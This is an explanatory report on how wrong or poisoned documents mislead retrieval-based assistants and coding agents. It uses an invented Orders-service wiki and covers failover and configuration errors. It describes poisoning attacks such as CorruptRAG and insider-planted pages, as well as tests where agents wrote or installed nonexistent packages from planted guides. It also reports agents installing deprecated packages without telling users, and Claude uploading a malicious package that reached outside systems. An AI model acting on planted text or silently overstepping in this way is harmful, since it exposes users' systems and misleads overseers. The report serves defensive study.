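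The single-search figure for the plain passage is the most worrying for ordinary errors. The model gave the false answer about half the time, even though it also had a passage containing the correct answer and the plain passage had no special wording to discredit that answer. The plain passage is an imperfect stand-in for an ordinary error, because a language model wrote it with the question in view, but an old manual page can fit a question just as closely.

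Korn recommends the agentic design for guarding against ordinary errors because repeated searches can find several sources that agree. That works on Wikipedia, where several articles may mention the same fact. In a company wiki, there may be only one page that gives 5.2, and another search could just as easily return the upgrade notes, which the agent could count as confirmation of 4.8.

The recursive design's advantage is hard to explain because its one false document was among thousands of passages instead of ten. The amount of genuine text may have protected it as much as the way it compared passages. The debate design was Korn's own version of the existing MADAM-RAG system, and it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with a clean store, so its results are weak evidence about debate in general.

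CorruptRAG outperformed the plain passage more because of its wording than because the search retrieved it more often. In the single-search design, its success rate across all 921 questions was 50 percentage points higher. Korn attributes 32 of those points to wording and 18 to more frequent retrieval.

Users would rarely have learned that the sources disagreed. The single-search design gave the correct answer and pointed out the conflict in 7.5% of its replies to CorruptRAG, according to a model that graded them. The grader counted about twice as many such replies as human labels did, so the true figure is probably nearer 4%. Another 11% of replies gave both answers without choosing between them.

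When the agentic design did give the false answer, 63% of its replies repeated at least one of the terms that CorruptRAG used to discredit the correct answer, compared with 34% for single search. An engineer could receive the wrong Orders version along with a warning that 5.2 is out of date, which would give them a reason to ignore a colleague who suggested 5.2.

Korn also found that the attack tended to mislead all four designs on questions with short answers. The median answer to these questions was 15 characters long, compared with 56 for questions that were more likely to resist the attack. Version and port numbers are short. A failover procedure is longer, which might give it some protection, but none of these experiments tested procedures.

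### What the attacker has to know

A common objection to these studies is that they assume the attacker knows the question in advance. Zou and colleagues let the attacker choose it, and Lu and colleagues list this assumption among their study's limitations. A person who plants a false page on the public web can't know what strangers will ask or how they will word it.

An attacker needs to know the subject of a question but does not need to guess every word, because exact wording matters only moderately. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested a defence in which the system rephrased each question before searching. On Natural Questions, DenialRAG's success rate fell by 8 to 16 percentage points across six models but remained between 52% and 78%. CorruptRAG's fell by at most 7 points. Korn's plain passage, which he did not adjust to rank well, reached the top ten results for about 61.5% of questions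 in a store of 2.68 million passages.

It is easy to predict what people will ask an internal wiki. Every new engineer and every outage brings up the same questions, such as which client version the Orders service needs, what its endpoint is and how to fail over its database. Many of these questions appear in page titles and old support tickets. An insider usually knows the correct answers too.

Insiders may also be able to test their false pages, which attackers in most of these studies can't do. The attackers in PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG couldn't query the target system, but an employee can normally ask the company's assistant a question, see from the reply whether a false page worked, and revise the page if it didn't.

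The objection is stronger for unusual incidents. An engineer facing a new combination of faults may describe symptoms that nobody predicted, and an agentic assistant may turn that description into several searches. A planted page about ordinary failover might still appear in the results, but the published success rates don't apply to such incidents.

The assumption is generally reasonable, then, for routine questions about versions, endpoints and standard procedures. But an insider also has to avoid being caught, which the experiments don't test. Many wikis record who changed a page and when, and a colleague who knows Orders may notice a wrong endpoint and correct it. These studies add a document and ask the question before anyone can correct it, so they don't show how long a planted page would last.

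## How fragments become one confident answer

Most of the tests described so far asked for a single fact. Yang and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers and warn that their findings may not carry over to written answers. An engineer who asks how to fail over the Orders database needs several facts in one reply, and the model may take them from different pages. It may also leave out the date on a page or the condition attached to a step.

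### Combining passages

Pinecone's *True, Relevant, and Wrong* uses the term "franken-answer" for a wrong answer assembled from accurate passages. In its invented example, a customer asks an electricity company's chatbot for a replacement toaster, and the search returns several correct policies. One covers toasters for 24 months after purchase, another covers those from a special programme for 12 months after enrolment, and a third offers vouchers in some regions instead of a new toaster. The model merges them into a list of steps that no customer could follow, and cites a source for each policy. Pinecone sells search software and offers no data, but the example shows why checking passages one at a time isn't enough, since the error appears only when the model combines them.

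*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on scientific questions that each required several facts. On average, the retrieved text contained the correct item for 87.3% of the wrong answers, but the model named a different item from the text, merged several, or answered too vaguely to name any. This figure is a share of wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes overall.

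Models also fill gaps with prior knowledge. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) includes a question about a software error that occurs on an incompatible Windows machine. The model suggested more general causes, such as a wrong image name or a missing credential. These guesses are sensible and were probably learned in training, but they would lead an engineer to look in the wrong place.

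### How dates, conditions and hedges disappear

Some of this information never reaches the model. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a document stated that a travel company introduced its booking platform in April 2019. The splitter cut off that sentence, so the retrieved passage began with the platform's launch and gave no date.

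The model can drop other details while writing. The technical documentation study sorted 100 faulty answers from two small models into four types. In 24 of them, the model had found the right material but left something out, such as a caveat or a condition. This happened in 7 of the larger model's 50 faulty answers and 17 of the smaller model's 50. In another type, the model miscopied commands, field names or version numbers.

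Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied the loss of qualifiers on a larger scale. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for three changes that make a claim broader:

- dropping a quantity, so that a result for 75% of patients becomes a result for patients in general
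- changing the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Llama 3.3 70B's summaries contained broad claims 69 to 73 percentage points more often than the original texts. The difference was 45 to 60 points for ChatGPT-4o and −1 to 20 points for the Claude models. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts.

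Peters and Chin-Yee found that instructing models to avoid inaccuracies made broad claims more likely, so asking for accuracy may not help. Setting the randomness of the output to zero reduced such claims considerably. A broad claim isn't necessarily false, and the newest models in the study date from early 2025. The study used scientific texts, but the same changes would matter in a runbook. An incident record might state that engineers once promoted the replica first. Rewritten in the present tense without "once", this becomes an instruction to promote the replica first.

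### The answer in the Orders example

Suppose an engineer asks how to switch Orders to its standby database and what settings client programs need afterwards. The search returns passages from the old page, the current page and the "Orders upgrade notes". The assistant might produce this answer:

> To fail over Orders:
>
> 1. Promote the replica.
> 2. Stop writes on the old primary.
> 3. Wait one minute for open connections to close.
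> 4. Point client programs to the new endpoint.
> 5. Check that they use client library version 4.8.
>
> Sources: Orders service guide, Orders service, Orders upgrade notes

The engineer would not see the following details.

| Steps | Origin | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Old page | The "deprecated" banner, and the words "on release 4, we usually" |
| 3 | The model's prior knowledge | The fact that no company page mentions a wait |
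| 4 | Current page | The condition "after upgrading the client to 5.2" |
| 5 | Upgrade notes and old page | The current page's different version number, 5.2 |

The banner disappeared when the software split the old page, and the model dropped the rest. The upgrade notes never contained any sign of doubt, because the engineer who wrote them didn't record that 4.8 came from the assistant.

No document has ever contained the procedure in this answer. The old page pairs version 4.8 with the retired endpoint, and the current page pairs 5.2 with the new one. Each pair worked when its author wrote it down. The answer pairs 4.8 with the new endpoint, a combination that perhaps nobody has tried. It also puts the failover steps in the old order, which can leave both databases accepting changes. An engineer who recognises the new endpoint in step 4 might reasonably conclude that the whole answer is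 up to date.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that 3% of the statements in a document store are wrong and that an answer relies on five of them. If each statement is wrong independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 14%

Wrong statements are rarely independent, since they cluster on neglected pages. The table compares three ways of distributing the same 3% of errors, assuming that users ask about every service equally often.

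| Where the wrong statements are | Answers with at least one wrong statement |
|---|---|
| Spread independently across the store | 14% |
| All on the pages of one service in ten, where 30% of statements are wrong | 8% overall, but 83% for the neglected services |
| On pages that are entirely wrong, with each answer drawn from one page | 3%, with all five statements wrong |

The 83% is 1 − 0.7^5, and a tenth of that gives the overall 8%. In all three cases an answer contains 0.15 wrong statements on average, so the overall share of affected answers cannot exceed 15%. Assuming independence therefore gives an overall share close to that limit, but it greatly understates the risk for someone who asks about a neglected service.

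The 3% may be the wrong starting point, because a search doesn't pick statements at random. In Murshed's test, the search ranked an outdated statement first for about half the questions, and two of the three pages behind the Orders answer give the wrong client version. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* also points out that a mistake early in the process tends to cause more later. And the formula counts only statements that are wrong by themselves, so it would find no error in the toaster answer.

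### Whether confidence falls when the passages are bad

A warning would help if models became less confident when their passages were wrong or in conflict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this by asking four small open models to state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, or ECE:

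ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and the last two terms are that group's actual accuracy and average stated confidence. A model that always claims 90% confidence but answers only half the questions correctly has an ECE of 0.4. With passages from an ordinary search of Wikipedia, the models' average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and search method.

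Liu and colleagues then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two passages that supported a wrong answer. Adding the contradictory passages barely changed the models' stated confidence but raised their ECE by about a third. Adding two irrelevant passages made the models more confident. The experiment didn't test larger models, which may behave differently.

The researchers trained models to fall back on prior knowledge when passages conflict, which improved calibration. That rule is reasonable for public facts, but a model has no prior knowledge of the Orders endpoint, so the most it could usefully do is report low confidence.

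Wrong answers can also sound more confident when the retrieved passages are false. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definitive). Wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher when all three passages were false than when the passages were accurate. Those based on accurate passages must therefore have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged. The likely explanation is that a false passage gives the model something definite to repeat. The study used 100 questions and two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and one person's ratings of tone are a rough measure.

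Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4, tell the user when a document contradicts their own knowledge. All five could reliably answer the questions without help, but each question came with a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. The model had to justify its choice in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The models were misled most often on psychology questions, where they also gave the fewest warnings.

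Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning text, which many chat products hide, than in the justification. Claude did the opposite. In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were more likely to give the correct answer. The most common failure was what Luo and colleagues call silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict. For a private fact, silent adoption is almost unavoidable if the search returns only the wrong page, because the model has no information that contradicts it.

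A developer can require the model to mention conflicts. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested a two-part format that gives the document's answer and the model's own answer, and states whether they disagree. With this format, 50% of one model's remaining wrong answers and 38% of another's included a warning. But the models also flagged a conflict for 13% and 14% of correct documents. The researchers didn't test whether people read the warnings or act on them. Users who see many false alarms may learn to ignore the real ones.

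### How citations affect trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted them. Reference links raised trust, and whether they were valid, broken or invented made no difference. Participants who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them.

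Li and Aral found that links had less influence on people with more education or with jobs in technology, so engineers may be harder to sway. The effect was also statistically significant for only three of the nine topics. Colouring text to show the model's confidence lowered trust, even when some of the text was marked as high confidence. Lower trust would be useful when an answer is wrong, but the colouring could also make an engineer doubt a correct answer.

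*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Answers with citations earned more trust, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Unlike Li and Aral, Ding and colleagues found that quality mattered, since random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that included citations (9.8%). Checking meant hovering over the citation to see its web address, so even fewer people can have read the source. An engineer about to change a live database has more at stake than a paid survey participant and might check more often, although an outage leaves little time to do so.

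Studies of which answers people prefer also disagree about whether citation quality matters. *Search Arena* (2025) estimated the increase in an answer's appeal at 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users hardly distinguished between them. In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly placed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations in total and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. People seem to care more about citation quality in some settings than in others, and they can see a mismatch with the reference list without opening any source.

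None of these experiments tested the kind of citation in the Orders answer. Their bad citations were broken, invented or unrelated to the claim, so a careful reader could detect the problem by following the link. The upgrade notes cited in the Orders answer exist, concern the right service and contain the number 4.8, so a reader who checks them carefully by the standards of these studies will still take the wrong answer as confirmed.

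### Why faithfulness checks pass these answers

A faithfulness check would pass every step in the Orders answer except the one-minute wait, which no passage supports, so the answer would score 4/5. The wait is probably harmless. If the developer removed it, the answer would score 4/4 but still give the wrong client version and failover order.

Splitting the answer into separate statements can also hide the failover error. Both Orders pages include instructions to promote the replica and to stop writes. If the program checks each instruction separately, it will find support for both on either page and would give the same score to either order. To detect any disagreement, it would have to check "promote the replica before stopping writes" as a single statement.

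Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, describe another gap. Many existing checks treat the retrieved documents as one source, so a claim passes if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it. In their example, an answer with six claims gets a perfect score although documents disagree about four of them. Their own method compares every claim with every document and calculates

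conflict ratio = contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

For version 4.8, the old page and the upgrade notes support the claim and the current page contradicts it, so the ratio is 1/3, which would alert a developer to the disagreement. But the method can't determine which document is right, and it would also flag the correct endpoint if the search returned the old one. If the search found only the upgrade notes, the ratio would be 0.

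Liu and colleagues used their method to test three models on 100 controversial questions for which the documents disagreed. With an ordinary prompt, 51% to 54% of the models' claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Prompts that asked for balance lowered this share by at most two percentage points, and the more strongly worded one raised it for one model. Controversial questions are an unusually hard case, but the result suggests that telling a model to be balanced won't reliably make it acknowledge disagreement.

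Faithfulness scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the documents. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for every search method, and 0.978 when the model received no documents at all. The software counted a claim as faithful unless it contradicted the supplied text, and with no text there was nothing to contradict. Developers mostly use these checks to find invented content. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* concentrates on cases in which the model received the correct passage, so any error must come from the model. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it leaves out cases in which the retrieved page is wrong.

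### What a list of search results shows

Stéphan Donzé, who runs the document-management company AODocs, compares ordinary search with a chatbot in BetaNews' *Combating misinformation with AI document management*. In his example, a sales representative needs a product's price. An ordinary search returns files called "Price list – 2025", "Special promotion schedule – Christmas 2023" and "LATAM pricing – 2022 (EXPIRED DO NOT USE)", and she picks the first. A chatbot gives her only a price, so she can't tell that it came from an expired list, and she quotes it to the customer.

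Donzé sells a remedy for this problem, and he may overstate how readily people accept a chatbot's answer. Li and Aral's participants trusted identical information less when they believed AI had produced it. But his main point doesn't depend on how much people trust the answer. File names show a reader that several price lists exist and that one has expired, which she can't tell from a single price.

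Citations could restore some of this information if they included each file's date and status. The Orders answer cites three sources but doesn't show that they disagree. A list of search results would at least show the pages separately, perhaps with the old page's "deprecated" banner in its preview. It would help less with the upgrade notes, which have no banner, a recent date and a title that closely matches a question about client versions.

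## Software configuration: versions, endpoints, parameters and packages

The engineer now has an answer that pairs client library 4.8 with the new Orders endpoint, and copies both values into a configuration file. A wrong value there might stop the program from starting, which would take a few minutes to fix. Or the program might run for months while sending bad data. The size of the error doesn't determine which happens. A missing decimal point will usually stop a build at once, but a valid version number from last year may cause no error message.

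### Which errors a test would reveal

The table sorts common errors by when ordinary development would expose them. Tests here are the automatic checks a team runs before releasing a change. A package is code published for others to install, usually through a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript).

| Value | Stops the build or start-up | Fails a test, if one covers it | Passes ordinary tests |
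|---|---|---|---|
| Version | A release that never existed | A release without a function that the program calls | A release whose functions behave differently in a case nobody tests |
| Endpoint | An address in an invalid format | An address where no server answers | A test system, or a server that now belongs to someone else |
| Parameter | A name or type that the software rejects | A value that breaks normal use | A value that matters only under heavy load or after a fault |
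| Package | A name that nobody has registered | A package with different functions | An abandoned package, or a stranger's package under the expected name |

Programming languages differ in how early they expose a wrong version. A Java program that calls a missing function won't compile. In Python, the error appears only when the program reaches that line, which could be months later if the line handles a rare fault. A change in behaviour is harder to notice. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3, and a test that checks only for crashes passes in both. The VersionRAG test showed that ordinary RAG often mixes up releases, so a developer can easily receive instructions for the wrong one.

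A wrong endpoint is easy to notice if the connection fails, but many test suites never contact the real address. They replace the remote service with a simulated one to run faster and avoid changing real data. Code that calls a retired endpoint then passes every test and fails on the first real request.

An endpoint that belongs to a test system is worse than one that fails, because it accepts requests and returns plausible data. Customers receive confirmations for orders that nobody will ship, and the company finds out only when customers complain or the accounts don't balance.

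An address can also pass to a new owner when a company lets a domain name lapse or abandons an address at a hosting provider. A program using the old address would then send its requests, perhaps with an access key, to a stranger. Web encryption doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary certificate shows only that the server's operator controls the name, which the new owner does. Models can also invent unregistered addresses without drawing on a faulty page, so correcting a wiki wouldn't prevent the problem. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, calls the criminal use of such addresses phantom squatting, and its examples include endpoints.

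Parameters are the settings that a program passes to a function or service. Some software rejects a misspelled setting, but other software ignores it and uses the default, so the engineer believes a limit is in force when it isn't. Wrong units can also go unnoticed. If a page gives a timeout of 30, intended as seconds, but the library uses milliseconds, requests may still succeed against a fast test server and fail when the real one is busy.

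A false statement about a default is particularly hard to find. Suppose a page wrongly claims that the Orders client retries failed requests automatically. An engineer who relies on the page adds no retry setting, so a colleague who reviews the change has no wrong value to spot.

### The Orders library and endpoint

Suppose also, in the invented example, that release 5 changed the client to send prices in cents instead of dollars, and that the company has switched off the retired server.

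| Client library | Endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | New | Orders arrive with the right prices |
| 5.2 | Retired | The connection fails |
| 4.8 | Retired | The connection fails |
| 4.8 | New | Orders arrive with prices 100 times too low |

An engineer who copied both values from the old page would get an error immediately. The mistake in the assistant's answer goes unnoticed because the endpoint is correct. The client sends 20 for a $20 item, the server records 20 cents, and both report success. Tests against a simulated server written for release 4 would pass too. To catch the error, someone would have to place an order through the real service and check the stored price. The company could have prevented it by making the new server reject requests from old clients.

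Even an obvious failure doesn't always lead the engineer back to the faulty page, because a refused connection looks much the same whether the address is wrong or the service is down. If the engineer pastes the error message into the assistant, the question will contain the retired address, which only the old page mentions. Keyword search would then favour that page again.

### What models copy from documentation

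A page about a software function usually has a description, a list of parameters and a code example, and these can disagree. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested what happens when one part is missing or wrong. They used 1,017 functions from four Python libraries that are less common in public code, so the models were less likely to know them. Each task consisted of a short program with one line missing and the output it should produce. A model filled in the line, and the researchers ran the program and compared its output with the expected output.

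Documentation helped a lot. For Polars, a data analysis library, the four models' average pass rate rose from 18% without documentation to 59% with the five pages BM25 ranked highest. The researchers then altered the pages. The table gives the relative change in pass rate, averaged over the four libraries, so −50% would mean a model solved half as many tasks as before.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B |
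|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example deleted | −58% | −68% | −75% | −67% |
| Description deleted | 0% | +3% | −10% | −7% |
| Parameter list deleted | +3% | 0% | +1% | 0% |
| Prefix added to function name in example | −5% | −37% | −13% | −37% |
| Prefix added to function name in text | −3% | −3% | −8% | −3% |
| Function name replaced by synonym in example | −5% | −3% | −8% | −13% |
| Function name replaced by synonym in text | −11% | −14% | −12% | −7% |
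| False parameter added in text | −2% | −6% | −2% | −4% |
| Parameters renamed in text | −13% | −14% | −10% | −5% |

Deleting the example did by far the most damage. The larger Qwen model's pass rates fell from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%. But the example on each page included the line that the model had to write, so deleting it removed the answer. It also removed the text that keyword search matched best. With the examples deleted, BM25 found the right page for at most a third of the tasks, compared with at least 72% under the other alterations. When the researchers supplied the right page directly, deleting the example lowered the same model's pass rates only from 79–90% to 56–84%.

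The evidence about wrong examples, as opposed to missing ones, is mixed. Adding a small prefix to a function's name did more harm in the example than in the text for all four models. Replacing the name with a synonym did more harm in the text for three of the four. Chen and colleagues suggest that models follow the example when the names in the example and the text are nearly the same, but show no clear preference when the names differ a lot. They did not test wrong parameters in the examples, so the study can't show whether those would do more harm there than in the parameter list.

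Wrong parameters in the text did limited harm, partly because Python often lets a program pass values without naming them. A model could also infer from the example that the added parameter was unnecessary, but not if the only example on the page contained the same error.

The type of question also matters. When the researchers described the Polars tasks in words, as someone consulting a wiki might, the average pass rate was 43% with complete pages, 39% without parameter lists, 33% without descriptions and 28% without examples.

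An accurate example can also mislead a model. In another test with 133 functions, the example on each page did something different from the task, and deleting it raised the pass rates of four of the five models. The smaller Qwen model's rate rose from 66% to 78%. The models had been copying details that suited only the example. In one case the task needed the setting "SAME", but the larger Qwen model copied "VALID" from the page. It chose correctly after the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting. Wiki pages often contain examples with a test endpoint that engineers know to replace, but a model might copy it into a live configuration.

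Familiarity with a library also protected models here. Adding the prefix in examples lowered GPT-4o mini's pass rate by only 1% for the very popular Pandas library, compared with 37% for the less common libraries. This fits the earlier finding that models resist outdated advice about popular software better than outdated advice about medicine. The Orders client would get even less protection than the less common libraries because, unlike them, it is not public.

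All the wrong function names in this study would count as noisy in the first table, because the functions don't exist and Python reports an error when it reaches them. The models had only one attempt, whereas a current coding agent could run the program, see the error and try again, so the pass rates may exaggerate the lasting harm from wrong names. They also don't measure the harm from a wrong value that runs without an error.

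### Packages that don't exist

Installing a package that doesn't exist should also cause an obvious error, but the name may stay in the project's files, and anyone can register it later. In *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Shmueli (2026) tested whether coding agents would write such names into projects. In March 2026, he audited Context Hub, the public source of documentation for coding agents.

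Shmueli wrote two integration guides, one for Plaid, which connects programs to bank accounts, and one for the payment service Stripe. Each listed an invented package as a requirement. He served the guides from his own disk through Context Hub's software, without uploading them to the public collection. Three Claude models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, then set up projects from the guides. Each model used each guide ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 240 isolated runs. A program searched the resulting files for the exact name of the invented package.

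| Guide and result, out of 40 runs per model | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: wrote the package into the project's code and requirements | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Plaid: added it to the agent's instruction file | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid: warned the user | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Stripe: wrote the package into the project's code and requirements | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stripe: added it to the agent's instruction file | 36 | 23 | 15 |
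| Stripe: warned the user | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku wrote the false requirement every time and never mentioned a problem. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package but also wrote it into the project in the same session, so a warning does not guarantee that the package is absent from the files.

Opus never added the package to the code or requirements. Shmueli didn't count refusals separately, so it's unclear whether Opus declined to follow the guide or just left the package out. In 31 of the 40 Stripe runs it gave no warning, so the user wouldn't have learned that the guide was wrong. In 15 of those 40 runs it recorded the package in the project's instruction file. Later sessions would load that file automatically, and a less careful model might then install the package.

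Shmueli discloses that he develops LAP, a competitor to Context Hub. The totals in his report match the detailed results for each effort level, and an exact text search leaves little room for favourable scoring. The design of the test is a bigger concern. He instructed the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation, so the experiment measured how agents behave when the user has already told them to trust the page. His guides also directed the agents to change the instruction file, which is closer to prompt injection than to a false fact. The experiment didn't test whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted the guides.

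### Unregistered names in companies' own documentation

Companies have published the same kind of error without any attacker being involved. Many websites now offer a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI agents and may include installation commands. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes an Israeli startup's scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The startup found 8,265 of these files, and 120 of them (about 1.5%), each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

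Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the startup as Pandex and gives slightly different totals of 8,565 files and 237 faulty references. The Russian magazine Хакер, in *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), reports the same number of files as Schneier, and 227 references. The discrepancy hardly affects the rate.

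The causes are mostly ordinary ones that can damage any document store. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists renamed and abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation that a model invented. People rarely open an llms.txt file, so they are unlikely to notice an error in one. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that a plugin had generated two thirds of the 584,107 files it examined.

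Pandex then registered a handful of the free names and published harmless packages that contacted its server when they ran. According to Schneier, the server received a response from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, then a few dozen more from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Security scanners install new packages to inspect them, so a response alone doesn't prove that an agent followed the documentation, but those records are good evidence that some did. The reports don't give the number of responses that came from agents, or the number of agents that encountered the same names and didn't install the packages.

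Tom's Hardware also reports how often agents ran the package when Pandex asked them to build and run a project using a company's documentation. The request didn't mention llms.txt and contained no hidden instruction. Two OpenAI models, which the article calls GPT-5 Luna and Sol, ran the package at least 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, at medium effort, ran it 30% of the time. The article doesn't give the number of runs.

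The login service Clerk had published a command whose name nobody had claimed on npm, and a stranger registered that name before Pandex did and used it to distribute malware. According to Хакер, Clerk replied that the command was safe for agents that had already installed the program from Clerk's plugin, but could otherwise fetch the malware. The instruction was correct only under a condition that an agent could easily miss, just as the new Orders endpoint is correct only after an upgrade to 5.2. Clerk has fixed the file. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that nobody knows whether the command led to real infections.

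An unregistered package name differs from most documentation errors because its effect can change while the page stays the same. At first the installation fails, and the developer looks for the right package. If a stranger later registers the name, the same command installs the stranger's package. A team that tested its instructions last month therefore can't assume they are still safe.

### When an agent runs the command

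An engineer who copies a wrong command from a page has time to notice an odd name or look up the publisher before running it. A coding agent with permission to run commands can read the page and install the package within seconds, and some packages run their own code during installation. In Shmueli's test, the agents only had to write the false name into a file, so a person could still have caught it before installing anything, but the agents in Pandex's test installed and ran the package. Alon Hertz, one of the Pandex researchers, told an interviewer that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question those documents either.

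Agents can also make some errors less disruptive. If an installation fails, an agent can read the error message, find the correct package name and carry on, often faster than a person would. But the failure was the best clue that the page was wrong, and an agent that works around it without telling anyone leaves the page uncorrected for the next reader.

Agents also don't always act on the clues they find. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes sessions, collected by the security firm Glow, in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside services. In one session, the agent looked up a package and saw the notice "This package is deprecated." It installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

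The agent appears to have taken the old name from its training data in 98% of the sessions, and the user asked for it in the rest, so documentation wasn't the source of these errors. An accurate, current page might still have helped. Glow examined only sessions that involved abandoned servers, so its figures don't show how often agents choose one. The old servers still work, so a test of the finished program would pass. However, the maintainers stopped supporting the servers in May 2025 and won't fix the four serious security flaws that Glow found in them.

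An AI agent can also register the missing package name itself. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude found a document instructing developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and reached 15 systems outside the test. One of them belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs packages to analyse them.

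## Operational guidance and emergency procedures

A developer who copies a wrong version number can usually correct it and rerun the program, but an engineer who carries out a wrong failover step has already changed the system that customers use and may not be able to change it back. Emergency procedures can also be wrong in more ways than version numbers, because the order of the steps and the conditions under which they apply matter as much as the words and numbers.

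### What a procedure has to get right

Suppose the current Orders page contains a complete failover runbook. Some of its invented lines follow, with the consequences of getting each one wrong.

| Part | Line in the runbook | If the assistant changes it or leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Stop writes on the old primary before promoting the replica | Both databases accept changes |
| Precondition | Check that the replica has copied every change | The company loses the changes that the replica lacks |
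| Threshold | Fail over only if orders have been failing for five minutes | The engineer starts a risky procedure for a fault that would have cleared |
| Contact | Phone number of the database team | The engineer calls someone who has changed jobs |
| Stop condition | If the old primary still accepts writes, call the database team before promoting | The engineer carries on when the safe choice is to wait |

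By default, pg_auto_failover, a tool that manages failover for the PostgreSQL database, sets a replica aside once it falls more than 16 MB behind and doesn't allow failover until the replica is healthy again. A runbook that gave this limit as 16 GB would look just as normal, but an engineer following it could promote a replica missing about a thousand times as much data.

Ubuntu's *Switchover / failover* instructions include a promotion command for the worst case, in which the primary and every fully synchronised replica fail together. The engineer should run it only when the last remaining database is available and its status shows that the group has lost its majority. If the retrieval software split the page just below those two conditions, the command would look like the normal way to promote a database in the retrieved passage.

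Industrial procedures can leave even less room for error. *AutoGraph* (2025), a paper on automating procedures in nuclear control rooms, includes a test step that checks whether parameter 2LAB10CF801D reads 88.49 kg/s. Another step checks a parameter whose name differs only in its last letter. In the same list, the names for a pressure, a temperature and a water level differ only by one letter in the middle.

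Steps in the wrong order are hard to detect by searching for wrong words, because there may be none. But the correct order is often public knowledge, so a model has some chance of noticing the mistake. For example, according to PostgreSQL's *Failover* page, having two servers act as the primary leads to "confusion and ultimately data loss". Percona, which publishes software for running PostgreSQL, tells users to shut down or delete the old primary before promoting the standby.

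### Three orders during a failover

In its answer about Orders, the assistant told the engineer to promote the replica before stopping writes on the old primary. Suppose the old primary is slow but still working, and both databases contain every order up to number 1000. Some of the company's server programs keep using their open connections to the old primary. One program restarts just after the promotion and connects to the new primary.

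| Time | Event | Old primary | New primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The engineer promotes the replica | Last order is 1000 | Last order is 1000 |
| 10:01 | Ana orders a camera through an old connection | Order 1001: Ana, camera | No record of Ana's order |
| 10:02 | Ben orders a kettle through the restarted program | No record of Ben's order | Order 1001: Ben, kettle |
| 10:03 | Cara cancels order 998 through an old connection | Order 998 cancelled | Order 998 still open |
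| 10:04 | The engineer stops writes on the old primary | Accepts no more changes | Accepts all new changes |

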